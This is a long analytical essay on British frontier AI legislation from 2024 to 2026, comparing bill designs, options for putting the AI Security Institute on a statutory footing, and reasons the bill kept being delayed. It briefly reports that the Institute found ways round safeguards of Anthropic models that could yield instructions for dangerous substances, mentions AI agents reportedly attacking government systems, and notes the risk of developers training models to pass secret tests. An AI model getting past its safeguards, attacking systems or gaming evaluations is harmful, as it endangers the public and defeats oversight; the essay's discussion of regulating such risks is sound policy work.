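A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, focused on emergencies. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker writes that the report found the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis. The report's proposals include incident reporting and powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. According to TIME, the plan could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

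### The designs part by part

The table compares the reported 2024 bill with the main proposals from outside government. "Open" means the bill or proposal leaves the point unsettled or does not deal with it.

| Design | Scope | Duties before release | Incidents and whistleblowers | Power to stop | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill of 2024, as reported | Developers of the most powerful models | Give the model to the Institute for testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
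| Holmes | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Training data records, labels, audits | Open | Open | Left to regulations |
| ControlAI, licensing plan | Training above 10²⁵ operations, large data centres, applications | Licence before training starts | Open | Shutdown orders | Open |
| ControlAI, superintelligence bill | Work in the UK on superintelligence or its precursors | Precautions during development | Protection for people who report offences | Suspension notices, emergency directions | Up to life in prison, or 10% of turnover |
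| Tony Blair Institute | Well-resourced developers | Risk management and reports to government | Incident reporting, perhaps whistleblowing services | Delayed release as an option | Interim powers for ministers |
| Ritchie | The largest models | Mandatory testing, Seoul commitments | Open | Some models blocked | Open |

Deciding which models to cover is harder than Labour's phrase "handful of companies" suggests. One option is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which a company can estimate before training begins. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order used ten times as many. A Californian bill, SB 1047, used a training cost of $100 million. The Tony Blair Institute considered all of these imperfect, since training gets cheaper and a small model built for a harmful purpose could fall below the thresholds. It suggested combining several measures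 and updating them over time.

ControlAI's superintelligence bill relies on capabilities instead, which would cover a small but dangerous model. But a developer may not know what its model can do until it has trained it, and experts may disagree about whether an improvement is "material". For a frontier AI bill, a combined threshold that ministers can update through regulations seems better. Parliament would need to set a deadline for the first regulations, because ministers could otherwise leave the law without effect.

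The designs differ over who should test AI systems. The 2024 bill would have had government specialists do it. The Tony Blair Institute preferred to hold companies responsible for showing that their systems are safe, with the AI Security Institute developing the standards and conducting evaluations where they help its research. ControlAI's licensing plan would go further and forbid any system without a "robust safety case", a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the developer can keep the system's dangerous capabilities under control. None of the outside designs in the table sets a minimum number of days for testing, which leaves the problem of last-minute handovers to regulations.

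ControlAI's superintelligence bill has the most developed rules on inspection. Inspectors could enter business premises and demand access to an AI system, then test it without the company watching. The company could not keep a copy of the test, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass it.

Its rules on incidents are weaker. Companies that supply computing power would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, but developers would have no general duty to report accidents. To encourage honesty, the draft would reduce the legal risk for companies that report an accident and had taken the required precautions. A developer could still say nothing if it considered its accident minor. The Tony Blair Institute's approach, which includes incident reporting in the bill, would better suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

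Whistleblowers matter because staff often know about a problem long before any government does. ControlAI's draft would give whistleblowers a secure, anonymous channel to a law enforcement authority, and immunity from prosecution if they had acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach. It would also make retaliating against them a crime. A British law would give much less protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

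Only ControlAI's draft sets out in detail how a government could order a halt. The home secretary could issue a suspension notice to a company that had probably broken the rules, if its work risked contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction would not require a breach. It could last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it only after giving Parliament reasons. Under ControlAI's shorter plan, a board could order the shutdown of models and applications with no such limits.

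Under the draft, an individual could face life in prison for developing superintelligence. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million for each day that the offence continued. Obstructing an inspector could lead to two years in prison. The other designs either leave penalties to regulations or say little about them.

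### A US company launches a model in Britain

Suppose a company in California plans to offer a new model to British users in four weeks. It trained the model in the United States with more than 10²⁵ operations and will run it on American servers. It has a small sales office in London and many British customers.

The 2024 bill, as reported, would have required developers to give their models to the AI Security Institute. If it had also made the promises that companies made in Seoul binding, each developer would have had to assess its model against its own risk thresholds and cancel the launch if it could not stay within them. The 2025 version would probably have required much the same, plus any copyright rules Parliament decided on. The law explored under Starmer would also have required a test before release.

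Holmes's bill would not delay a developer's product launch, but the developer would have to appoint an AI officer, send the Authority its training data records, label the product and allow an audit. Each of its British business customers would also need an AI officer.

Under ControlAI's licensing plan, the company would have needed permission much earlier, before it started training. The plan doesn't explain how a British regulator would license work in California. In practice, the regulator could probably only keep the model off the British market until the company had submitted its safety plans.

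ControlAI's much harsher superintelligence bill might require nothing of a company that develops its AI abroad and has only a sales office in the UK. An offence would have to involve activities in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work happened there, and a sales office would probably not be enough. The home secretary could still send the company an emergency direction, but ignoring it would not be an offence if all the relevant work took place abroad. A company that did much of its research in London, as Google DeepMind does, would be far more exposed. ControlAI intends the British ban on superintelligence as a first step, and its draft would oblige the government to seek an international one.

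Ritchie's regulator would require the test and an account of how the company manages the risks, and could refuse to admit the model. The Tony Blair Institute would ask for less, because Britain would not need to repeat public safety tests that the model had already passed in another country that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, such as the United States. This would save time, but it depends on the Americans sharing their results. Such a rule would have given ministers little reason to object in September 2026, when the White House wanted US agencies to test models first.

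A duty on foreign companies works only if Parliament attaches it to something that happens in Britain. Breese reports that the picture agency Getty Images dropped the part of its copyright claim against Stability AI that concerned the training of an image generator, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A licence for training would have the same weakness, but a duty on anyone who supplies a frontier model to British users would apply wherever the model was trained.

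Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, proposed a wider test, under which the law could apply to any company whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This would cover a model that nobody sells in Britain but that a criminal elsewhere could use against a British hospital. British authorities would normally rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep their own powers for emergencies. A London court might well rule against a foreign company under this test, but it would be harder to make the company pay or change a model in California.

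The company in the example has British customers, which gives the authorities some leverage. They could fine it and collect from its revenue or assets in the UK. The Tony Blair Institute also listed two other options: shutting the company out of government contracts, or out of resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. A company that wants to sell to the National Health Service would take this seriously. But the institute doubted that fines do much to change companies' behaviour, and thought Britain could not easily block a release worldwide without help from other countries.

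Blocking a model only in Britain would protect people from some harms but not others. Ritchie gives the example of a chatbot that users can easily draw into sexual conversations with children. Keeping it out of Britain would remove most of that danger there, even if Americans kept using it. But if a model helped someone abroad create a pandemic, a British ban would not affect the virus's spread. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reynolds worries companies would respond to a British law by withholding their newest models. That risk is greater with a demanding licence than with a short test that a company already does voluntarily.

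If the company published the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, British users could download the model and run it on their own machines, so a later order to withdraw it would achieve very little. Chinese developers are releasing more and more models this way, and such models are difficult to control once released, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November 2026. Caputo and colleagues would offer these developers free evaluations and safety certificates to draw them into the system. A developer that wants British business customers might accept, since a certificate would help it sell, but one that only puts its model online has little to gain.

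## Ways to give the AI Security Institute a legal basis

Every design for a frontier AI bill needs somebody to examine the models, and most ministers and campaigners have had the AI Security Institute in mind. They often say that it needs a "statutory footing", but the phrase can mean three things:

- a founding Act, which would secure the Institute's existence and independence, so that ministers alone could not close it or change its purpose
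- information powers, which would let it demand models, documents and test results, so that a developer who refused would be breaking the law
- blocking powers, which would make it a regulator that could stop a developer from releasing a model.

Parliament could grant any of these without the other two. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data in England, has a founding Act, the Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018, but very little power. Health and care bodies must take the Guardian's guidance into account, but a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the power to punish them for misusing data. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch, a unit of the Department for Transport, has no founding Act, but regulations under the Civil Aviation Act 1982 allow its inspectors to demand evidence after a crash. It can only recommend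 changes, while the Civil Aviation Authority has the power to ground an airline.

### What ministers offered and what others asked for

Peter Kyle made his clearest promise, an offer of a founding Act, on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour took office. In a written statement, published as UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he said the planned legislation would put the Institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI".

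In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the bill would turn the Institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the newspaper's report, which appears in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. A month later he assured MPs that developers would not face stricter testing conditions once the voluntary code became law, as Hersey reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (2024).

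"Arm's-length" is a weaker promise than "statutory footing", because the government also counts executive agencies as arm's-length bodies, and ministers can create or close those without an Act. The bill also aimed to make the testing agreements binding. This would have required companies to hand over their models, giving the Institute much of the benefit of information powers, but it isn't clear who would have enforced it. Kyle did not offer the Institute a power to block releases in any of these statements.

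The offer soon became vaguer. A government statement from early 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, still promised binding requirements on developers but said only that the law would "strengthen the role" of the Institute, which ministers could do by increasing its budget. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the Institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions that October, and Baroness Lloyd answered for the government by describing the Institute's research. By April 2026 Narayan was describing the Institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, which it can do without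 any Act.

Proposals from outside government differ on whether the AI Security Institute should be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute wanted a founding Act for an independent technical body and opposed making it a regulator. Under its plan, the AI Security Institute could share what it learned with sector regulators and the public, within limits that protected trade secrets. It would also report publicly on whether developers were keeping to the rules, but others would enforce them. ControlAI's licensing plan would make the AI Security Institute the regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favours a separate regulator. It treats the lack of a legal right to see models and the lack of a power to stop them as two different gaps.

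*Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, a petition on UK Parliament's website from one member of the public or a small group, asked for all three kinds of legal basis. It called for legal authority to evaluate models before release and block those that pose a threat. It also proposed placing teams from the Institute inside the sector regulators. The petitioners thought an Act would protect the Institute's "impartiality and longevity".

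The petition opened on 8 May 2025 and was due to close six months later. Parallel Parliament, which tracks petitions, counted 15 signatures while it was open and projected a final total of 84. A petition needs 10,000 signatures for a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. The low count probably reflects a lack of publicity more than opposition. In YouGov polling reported in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, about three-quarters of the public supported giving the Institute statutory regulatory powers. Still, many of those people had probably never heard of the Institute before the poll, and agreeing with a survey question takes less commitment than campaigning for a law.

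### The Institute's place in government since July 2026

The Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. As of 30 November 2026, four months after the government announced DSIT's abolition, the Institute's web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described it as part of DSIT. The letter is by the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

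The UK government's fact sheet on the changes places a new AI Taskforce, which drives overall AI strategy, in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Taskforce and the Institute share at least one senior figure. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the Institute's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back from those jobs at the end of September and become the Institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser.

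Parliament did not vote on the move. The prime minister decides how to divide work between departments and then informs Parliament. In April 2026, for example, Keir Starmer told Parliament in a written statement that a national security fund had moved to the Cabinet Office (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

MPs vote on departments' budgets, but usually after a reorganisation has happened. When DSIT took over digital teams from other departments in 2024, its most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby, told MPs that the staff were already working as one department. She said the money would be formally transferred later, through the supplementary estimates, which are the revised spending plans that go to Parliament late in the financial year (transcript: Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). An MP who objected to moving the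 Institute would have to vote against a whole department's spending plans.

Members could at least question the government, which faced an urgent question in the Lords about the end of DSIT (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, 2026). Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons Science Committee still did not know where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the Business Committee then called itself, asked to meet the Institute in July. On 7 September it wrote to de Zoete to complain that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

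Ministers had handled earlier changes similarly. Ten days after renaming the Institute in February 2025, Kyle explained the change to the chair of the Science Committee in his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) and made a written statement to Parliament.

A founding Act would have protected the Institute's purpose and existence during its move between departments. It would not necessarily have prevented the move, because ministers can usually change which department is responsible for a statutory body. It could also have required an annual report to Parliament, which the committees could have examined while they waited for a meeting.

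The Institute's closeness to the prime minister has advantages. Burnham drew on conversations with the Institute when he warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. An independent body might have found it harder to get his attention. But the public saw this letter because the prime minister wanted it published, and another prime minister might keep such a warning private. A founding Act could let the Institute decide for itself whether to publish its warnings.

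### Five forms the Institute could take

The table sets out the usual arrangements for each form. An Act could vary most of them.

| Form | Who appoints its head | Who controls its budget | What it can compel | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department, as now | Ministers and senior officials | The department | Nothing, unless an Act gives powers to its minister or staff | Ministers |
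| Executive agency | The department | The department sets it; the agency manages it and publishes accounts | The same as a unit | Ministers |
| Statutory arm's-length body | A minister appoints the chair; the board usually chooses the chief executive | A minister sets the grant; the board spends it | Only what its Act allows, which may be nothing | Parliament, unless the Act lets ministers do it |
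| Full regulator | Usually the same as a statutory body | A government grant, fees from companies, or both | Models and information; it could also halt a release | Usually Parliament |
| Adviser to a separate regulator | Depends on which of the first three forms it takes | The same, perhaps with payments from the regulator | Nothing itself, unless it has information powers; the regulator gives the orders | Depends on its form |

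A unit inside a government department is the quickest option to set up because it needs no legislation. Rishi Sunak's government told MPs that legislation takes about a year on average, while the next set of models was due within six months, according to a UK Parliament transcript. That was a good reason to start without an Act in 2023, but it is a weaker reason for still not having one three years later.

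The Tony Blair Institute argued in a paper that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government unit, was less effective because it never gained the independence ministers had intended for it. The centre was later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The Institute's funding is also hard to track under this arrangement. The Tony Blair Institute put the government's allocation to the AI Security Institute at £400 million up to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, and asked for more openness about how the AI Security Institute used its money. The 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but the government announced it as one sum for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so outsiders can't tell from that figure how much the AI Security Institute will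 get.

Parliament could give the Institute strong powers without changing its form, as it has done for air accident investigators. Because the Institute is legally part of its department, an Act would probably give the powers to a minister, and Institute staff would use them on the minister's behalf. This would solve the problem of access fairly simply. It would not make the Institute more independent, and a minister seeking investment from an AI company could choose not to use the powers.

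As an executive agency, the Institute would have its own chief executive and published accounts, but it would remain legally part of the department. Ministers could create the agency quickly and truthfully say that they had put the Institute at arm's length. They could also merge or close it just as quickly, so the Institute would still lack the permanent remit that Kyle promised in July 2024.

The Tony Blair Institute favours a statutory arm's-length body and suggested the National Data Guardian as a model. The comparison is useful, but it also shows the limits of statutory independence, since the health secretary appoints the Guardian. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, may be a better guide on permanence. Under its 2022 Act, ministers cannot dissolve ARIA during its first ten years, but can do so through regulations after that. Ten years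 of security could help the AI Security Institute recruit, since it pays less than the private sector. However, no founding Act would guarantee it enough money, and ministers who lost interest could keep the body but cut its grant.

A full regulator would need much more than the Institute has now. It would have to publish its rules, hear companies' objections and defend its decisions in court, so it would need lawyers and investigators as well as researchers. In one paper, the Tony Blair Institute said a new regulatory function would probably take several years to set up. Fees from developers could cover some of the regulator's costs, and the Tony Blair Institute pointed out in the same paper that companies in many other regulated sectors help pay for safety testing.

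If the Institute advised a separate regulator, it would test a model and the regulator would decide how to respond. The Act would have to let one of them demand the model, because otherwise the Institute would have no means of getting the evidence the regulator needed. The regulator would also need enough specialists to understand and question the findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar split for the private firms that check AI systems. The Institute would help to set the standard for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, could certify firms that met it.

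### Whether the testers should also regulate

According to Westminster Brief's transcript, a member of the House of Lords said in June 2026 that the Institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic had released the models anyway, and the peer asked the government to let the Institute delay or prevent such launches.

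The example doesn't prove that the Institute should have blocked the release of these models. Skilled testers can usually find a way past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems or judged the rest tolerable. A regulator would need a rule for how serious a weakness must be to block a release, and Britain has not set one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of agreed risk thresholds as the first gap.

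Another argument for giving the decision to the testers is practical. Few people can judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, and many of those who work for the British government are already at the Institute. A separate regulator would have to compete for them or rely on staff elsewhere to explain the test results. The petitioners made a version of this argument when they said their plan would use "existing expertise".

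The Tony Blair Institute's main objection is that companies work well with the AI Security Institute because they trust and respect it as a technical body, and that turning it into a regulator would undermine this. Some of the paper's contributors worked for companies that would be regulated, but the argument is reasonable. Officials now receive unguarded models and confidential details of safeguards. If they could use what they found to stop a launch, a company's lawyers would have good reason to hand over only what the law required.

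Kyle also relied heavily on cooperation. He said in his statement on the change of name, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the work was rooted in "the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. However, the White House's request in September 2026 showed that the Institute can lose access without threatening anybody, so avoiding regulation protects the companies' candour against only one of the things that could end it.

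The risk to staff is harder to judge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff the Institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, though their concern is about new tasks in general. Researchers who joined to study AI might well dislike preparing enforcement cases, but others might be keener to join a body whose findings had consequences. The Business Committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which it says have made the Institute's work possible, but it also wants to fill the gaps in the law, so it evidently thinks ministers can do both.

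A stronger reason for caution is that legal powers could slow the Institute's testing. It can now redesign a test as soon as a new model makes the old one too easy. If a failed test could keep a product off the market, the company would want notice of the test, a chance to dispute it and a right of appeal. These safeguards would be fair, but they would take time. For a similar reason, the Tony Blair Institute wanted the Act to leave the details of testing and model access to expert bodies. Some of the AI Security Institute's influence doesn't depend on legal powers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other countries' safety institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect.

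A single body can both regulate products and test them. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, for example, decides which medicines may go on sale in Britain, and its laboratories test batches of vaccines before release. But it works with a mature science and long-established standards, and drug companies know what evidence they must provide. Frontier AI has little of this. Testers often learn about a new danger because a developer's staff mention something odd that no standard form would cover, and staff would be less likely to mention it if they feared it could lead to a ban.

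On balance, the arrangement for air accidents looks like the better model. The Institute would have a founding Act and a legal right to see models, and a different body would decide whether to stop a release. Companies would still have some reason to be guarded, since the regulator would read the Institute's findings. The Act could make them less guarded by limiting the use of information they volunteered. It would also have to specify who could act before the new regulator was ready. The Tony Blair Institute suggested letting ministers impose penalties in the meantime, based on evidence from the AI Security Institute, but warned that this could politicise enforcement.

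## Why the bill kept slipping, 2024 to 2026

A founding Act for the Institute, or a legal right to demand models, would have required a bill, and ministers kept postponing it. They never announced that they had dropped it. They moved the date, then expanded the plan, and by late 2025 had stopped giving dates. Their public explanations were short and general. Anonymous Labour sources gave more detail, mainly to the Guardian, but their accounts did not all agree.

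### No bill by Christmas 2024

The July 2024 King's Speech named no AI bill, but many people outside government assumed one would follow within months. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* and Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025) both give the end of 2024 as the originally expected date.

Ministers had not promised that date. According to Jackson, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the next year. The government could therefore let Christmas pass without breaking a public promise or having to explain the delay.

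Two months later, an unnamed source said that a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers had held it back for fear of putting companies off developing AI in Britain, according to Computing's summary of a Guardian report. The government was working hard to attract such companies at the time. It had given data centres the same protected status as energy and water, and was planning zones where companies could build them more quickly. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that, as Jackson notes, made little mention of safety.

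### Waiting for Washington in early 2025

By late February 2025 the bill was not expected until the summer at the earliest, according to three Labour sources cited by City AM. Jackson reports that anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had delayed it because they hoped to please the new Trump administration. According to Computing, fear of an American backlash had already held the bill up more than once.

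In the same Guardian story, a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals". That suggests a more mundane explanation, that ministers had nothing definite to introduce.

Officially, the government was still working on the bill. A spokesperson called AI regulation a priority, said ministers were refining their proposals and promised a public consultation "in due course", according to City AM. DSIT gave the Guardian much the same answer in March, adding that the proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment". Neither the spokesperson nor DSIT was reported as giving American policy as a reason for the delay.

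Events that winter made the unofficial explanation easy to believe. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", and the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China, France, India and Canada signed. City AM reports that Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, had drafted proposals to make the UK the main hub for American AI investment. A new law aimed at a handful of mostly American companies would have fitted poorly with those proposals.

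Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science Committee, made the suspicion public in March. When Kyle gave his timetable in November, she had understood that the bill was coming soon. She told the Guardian that her committee had asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, why there was no bill and whether ministers were responding to attacks on European regulation by Vance and Elon Musk. According to Jackson's summary, she warned that the government might push mandatory safety testing aside. Ministers could hardly dismiss the complaint as opposition politics, because Onwurah belonged to the governing party and her committee scrutinised DSIT. But she raised the American motive as a question and did not claim to have proof of it.

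Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, said the government had changed tack and was "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". The law firm Lewis Silkin, which quoted his remarks in March, thought people should now ask whether a bill would come as well as when.

On 29 April, Holmes asked Vallance in the House of Lords whether the government planned to introduce AI legislation that year. Vallance replied that the government remained committed to legislating and was "continuing to refine our proposals" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Government spokespeople had used almost the same words in February and March.

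### The broader bill of June 2025

In June Kyle dropped the short bill on testing in favour of a much larger one, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* put the likely date after May 2026. A bill introduced in summer 2025 could just about have met the timetable Kyle had set the previous November, but waiting until summer 2026 made that impossible. This was therefore the first delay to break a date a minister had given in public.

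Kyle's stated reason was that broader legislation could deal with the main concerns together. Board Stewardship reports that the narrower bill had stalled partly because ministers wanted to align with American policy and feared deterring technology investment. It links the addition of copyright to a backlash from artists.

That backlash had been building since the winter. The government's consultation on its plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works closed in late February, just as news of the earlier delay broke. The Daily Mail led one campaign against the plan, and the creative industries ran another, "Make It Fair", with support from the News Media Association. According to Computing, the campaigners argued that the plan would undermine British publishing and let American technology companies make billions at its expense.

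Putting copyright into the AI bill let ministers answer these critics, but it made the safety provisions much harder to pass. A duty to submit models for testing would have affected a few companies, most of which had already agreed to it in principle, while new copyright rules would affect every newspaper, record label and novelist, along with any start-up that wanted to train a model. The safety provisions had to wait until ministers settled the argument about who should be paid for training data.

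At London Tech Week that month, Kyle repeated the commitment to legislate. Other ministers were putting more weight on existing law. In a written answer on 23 June, Lord Vallance said that AI was "not unregulated in the UK" and that existing regulators should oversee the vast majority of systems at the point of use. This was compatible with a frontier AI bill, which would cover only the remaining systems, but it also gave ministers an answer when they had no bill to offer. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, DSIT later similarly insisted that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace.

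### From Kyle's departure to the 2026 King's Speech

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in a reshuffle in September 2025, and Liz Kendall took over at DSIT. Kyle had been the bill's main advocate in government and had said at the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The promised bill Kendall inherited had no text. City AM noted at the time that the government had not even published a consultation, more than a year after the election. Andrea Miotti, the chief executive of ControlAI, complained that there was "still no bill in sight".

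The official language changed after the reshuffle, although the reshuffle did not formally postpone the bill, which Kyle had already planned for the following session. On 17 November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions and could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Ministers of all parties use this formula to avoid revealing what is in the next King's Speech, so by itself it proves little. But Vallance had spoken in April of a commitment to legislate, and Kyle had said in June which session he had in mind.

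Parliament opened that next session on 13 May 2026. The King's Speech contained no AI bill, and there was no longer an expected date for one. The speech did include bills on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity, police reform and alignment with the European Union, among others. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, described a digital programme spread across many separate pieces of legislation. A King's Speech does not give reasons for omissions, so explanations for this one are inferences.

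In September 2026, after Starmer had left office, press reports suggested that his ministers had explored a law on testing models before release, but that the idea had lapsed in his last months. Ministers had not announced the law, so they had given no timetable for it or reason for dropping it. Starmer's political weakness probably contributed. Jones wrote in May that he was facing his sternest political test yet, and a prime minister in that position has little authority to spare for a bill the White House might dislike.

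### Burnham's reorganisation and after

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost immediately. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that he was merging DSIT with the business department and returning digital policy to the culture department.

Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, said in a written statement that technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy", and that the government wanted to spread responsibility for them across departments. This official reason had nothing to do with the bill. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, worried that AI policy would become too scattered for anyone to grasp. The business department got AI adoption and frontier technologies, the culture department got a unit that builds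 AI tools for government, and the prime minister's office got the AI Security Institute. It was unclear which of them would write a frontier AI bill.

The reorganisation also caused delays. An unnamed consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Rachel Coldicutt, another consultant, expected technology policy to get less attention while the culture department worked on online safety and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, looked for inward investment.

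On 24 July Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in his own office. He appointed Vallance, who had left his ministerial job, to chair it and report to him directly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would lead the Taskforce and attend Cabinet, restoring the Cabinet representation that AI policy had lost when DSIT closed three days earlier. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), gave the Taskforce the job of transforming public services and promoting growth. It compared the Taskforce to the Covid pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce and did not mention legislation.

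In the autumn, ministers stopped saying that they were refining a bill and began giving reasons for not having one. At Labour's party conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, Narayan argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese consulted, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Breese also reports that pressure on the government grew that autumn, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the industry's conduct and reports emerged of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada.

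Burnham gave a different reason on 30 November. When MPs asked him about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November summit that year. He accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but he set no date for a bill. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so a government that waited for the summit would have less than two years left to pass a bill.

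Burnham acknowledged the danger in the same session, telling MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", nearly two and a half years after his party's manifesto had promised binding regulation. Six days later Reynolds ruled out a law requiring independent tests. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass", Constantin reports.

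### Testing the explanations

The table rates seven common explanations for the main delays. "Reported" means a minister, an official or an unnamed source gave that explanation at the time or soon afterwards. "Possible" means the explanation fits the dates but rests on inference. "Unlikely" means the dates or other events count against it.

| Explanation | No bill by Christmas 2024 | Delay of February 2025 | Broader bill, June 2025 | No bill in King's Speech, May 2026 | No bill under Burnham |
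|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Washington | Possible | Reported | Reported | Possible | Possible |
| Growth and investment | Reported | Reported | Reported | Possible | Possible |
| Copyright dispute | Unlikely | Unlikely | Reported | Possible | Reported |
| Company lobbying | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Scarce parliamentary time | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
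| Turnover of ministers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| No agreed text | Reported | Reported | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The best-supported explanation for the delays is that the government feared losing investment. DSIT said publicly that its proposals had to encourage innovation and investment, and a source said privately that ministers had held back a finished bill because it might drive AI business away. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two Oxford researchers writing in the New Statesman, also attributed the government's hesitancy to "the fear of hobbling a potential cash cow".

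Concern about growth explains the government's general reluctance better than it explains the timing. Labour already wanted growth when it promised the bill, so something must have persuaded ministers that growth and regulation were harder to combine than they had thought. The concern also does not explain why they chose a broader bill in June 2025. That bill would have given investors more to worry about than the short one, although choosing it delayed the worry for a year.

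American policy is the obvious candidate for what changed. It fits the delay of February 2025 very well, since the Guardian's anonymous sources named it and the refusal to sign the Paris declaration came in the same month. Computing, Jackson and Lewis Silkin agree, but all three cite the Guardian, so they add little to the evidence. None of them identifies an American demand that Britain drop the bill, or a trade concession that depended on Britain doing so. The link to trade consists mostly of British hopes for investment, such as Mandelson's proposals.

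US influence cannot explain why the King's Speech of July 2024 did not name an AI bill. Joe Biden was still president and had issued an executive order on AI. Trump did not win the election until November, and even then Kyle kept promising to legislate. In December he told MPs what the new law would and would not require of developers.

Burnham's record also makes a general policy of deferring to Trump seem unlikely. In September 2026 he called at the United Nations for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, hours after Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described the two leaders as on a collision course. But giving a speech was less risky than passing a law. British officials were negotiating that same month to keep the Institute's access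 to American models, and Reynolds has since argued that legislation could lose Britain access to the newest ones. By late 2026 American influence probably came mainly from this fear of losing access to models, and less from the wish to please a new president that sources had described in 2025.

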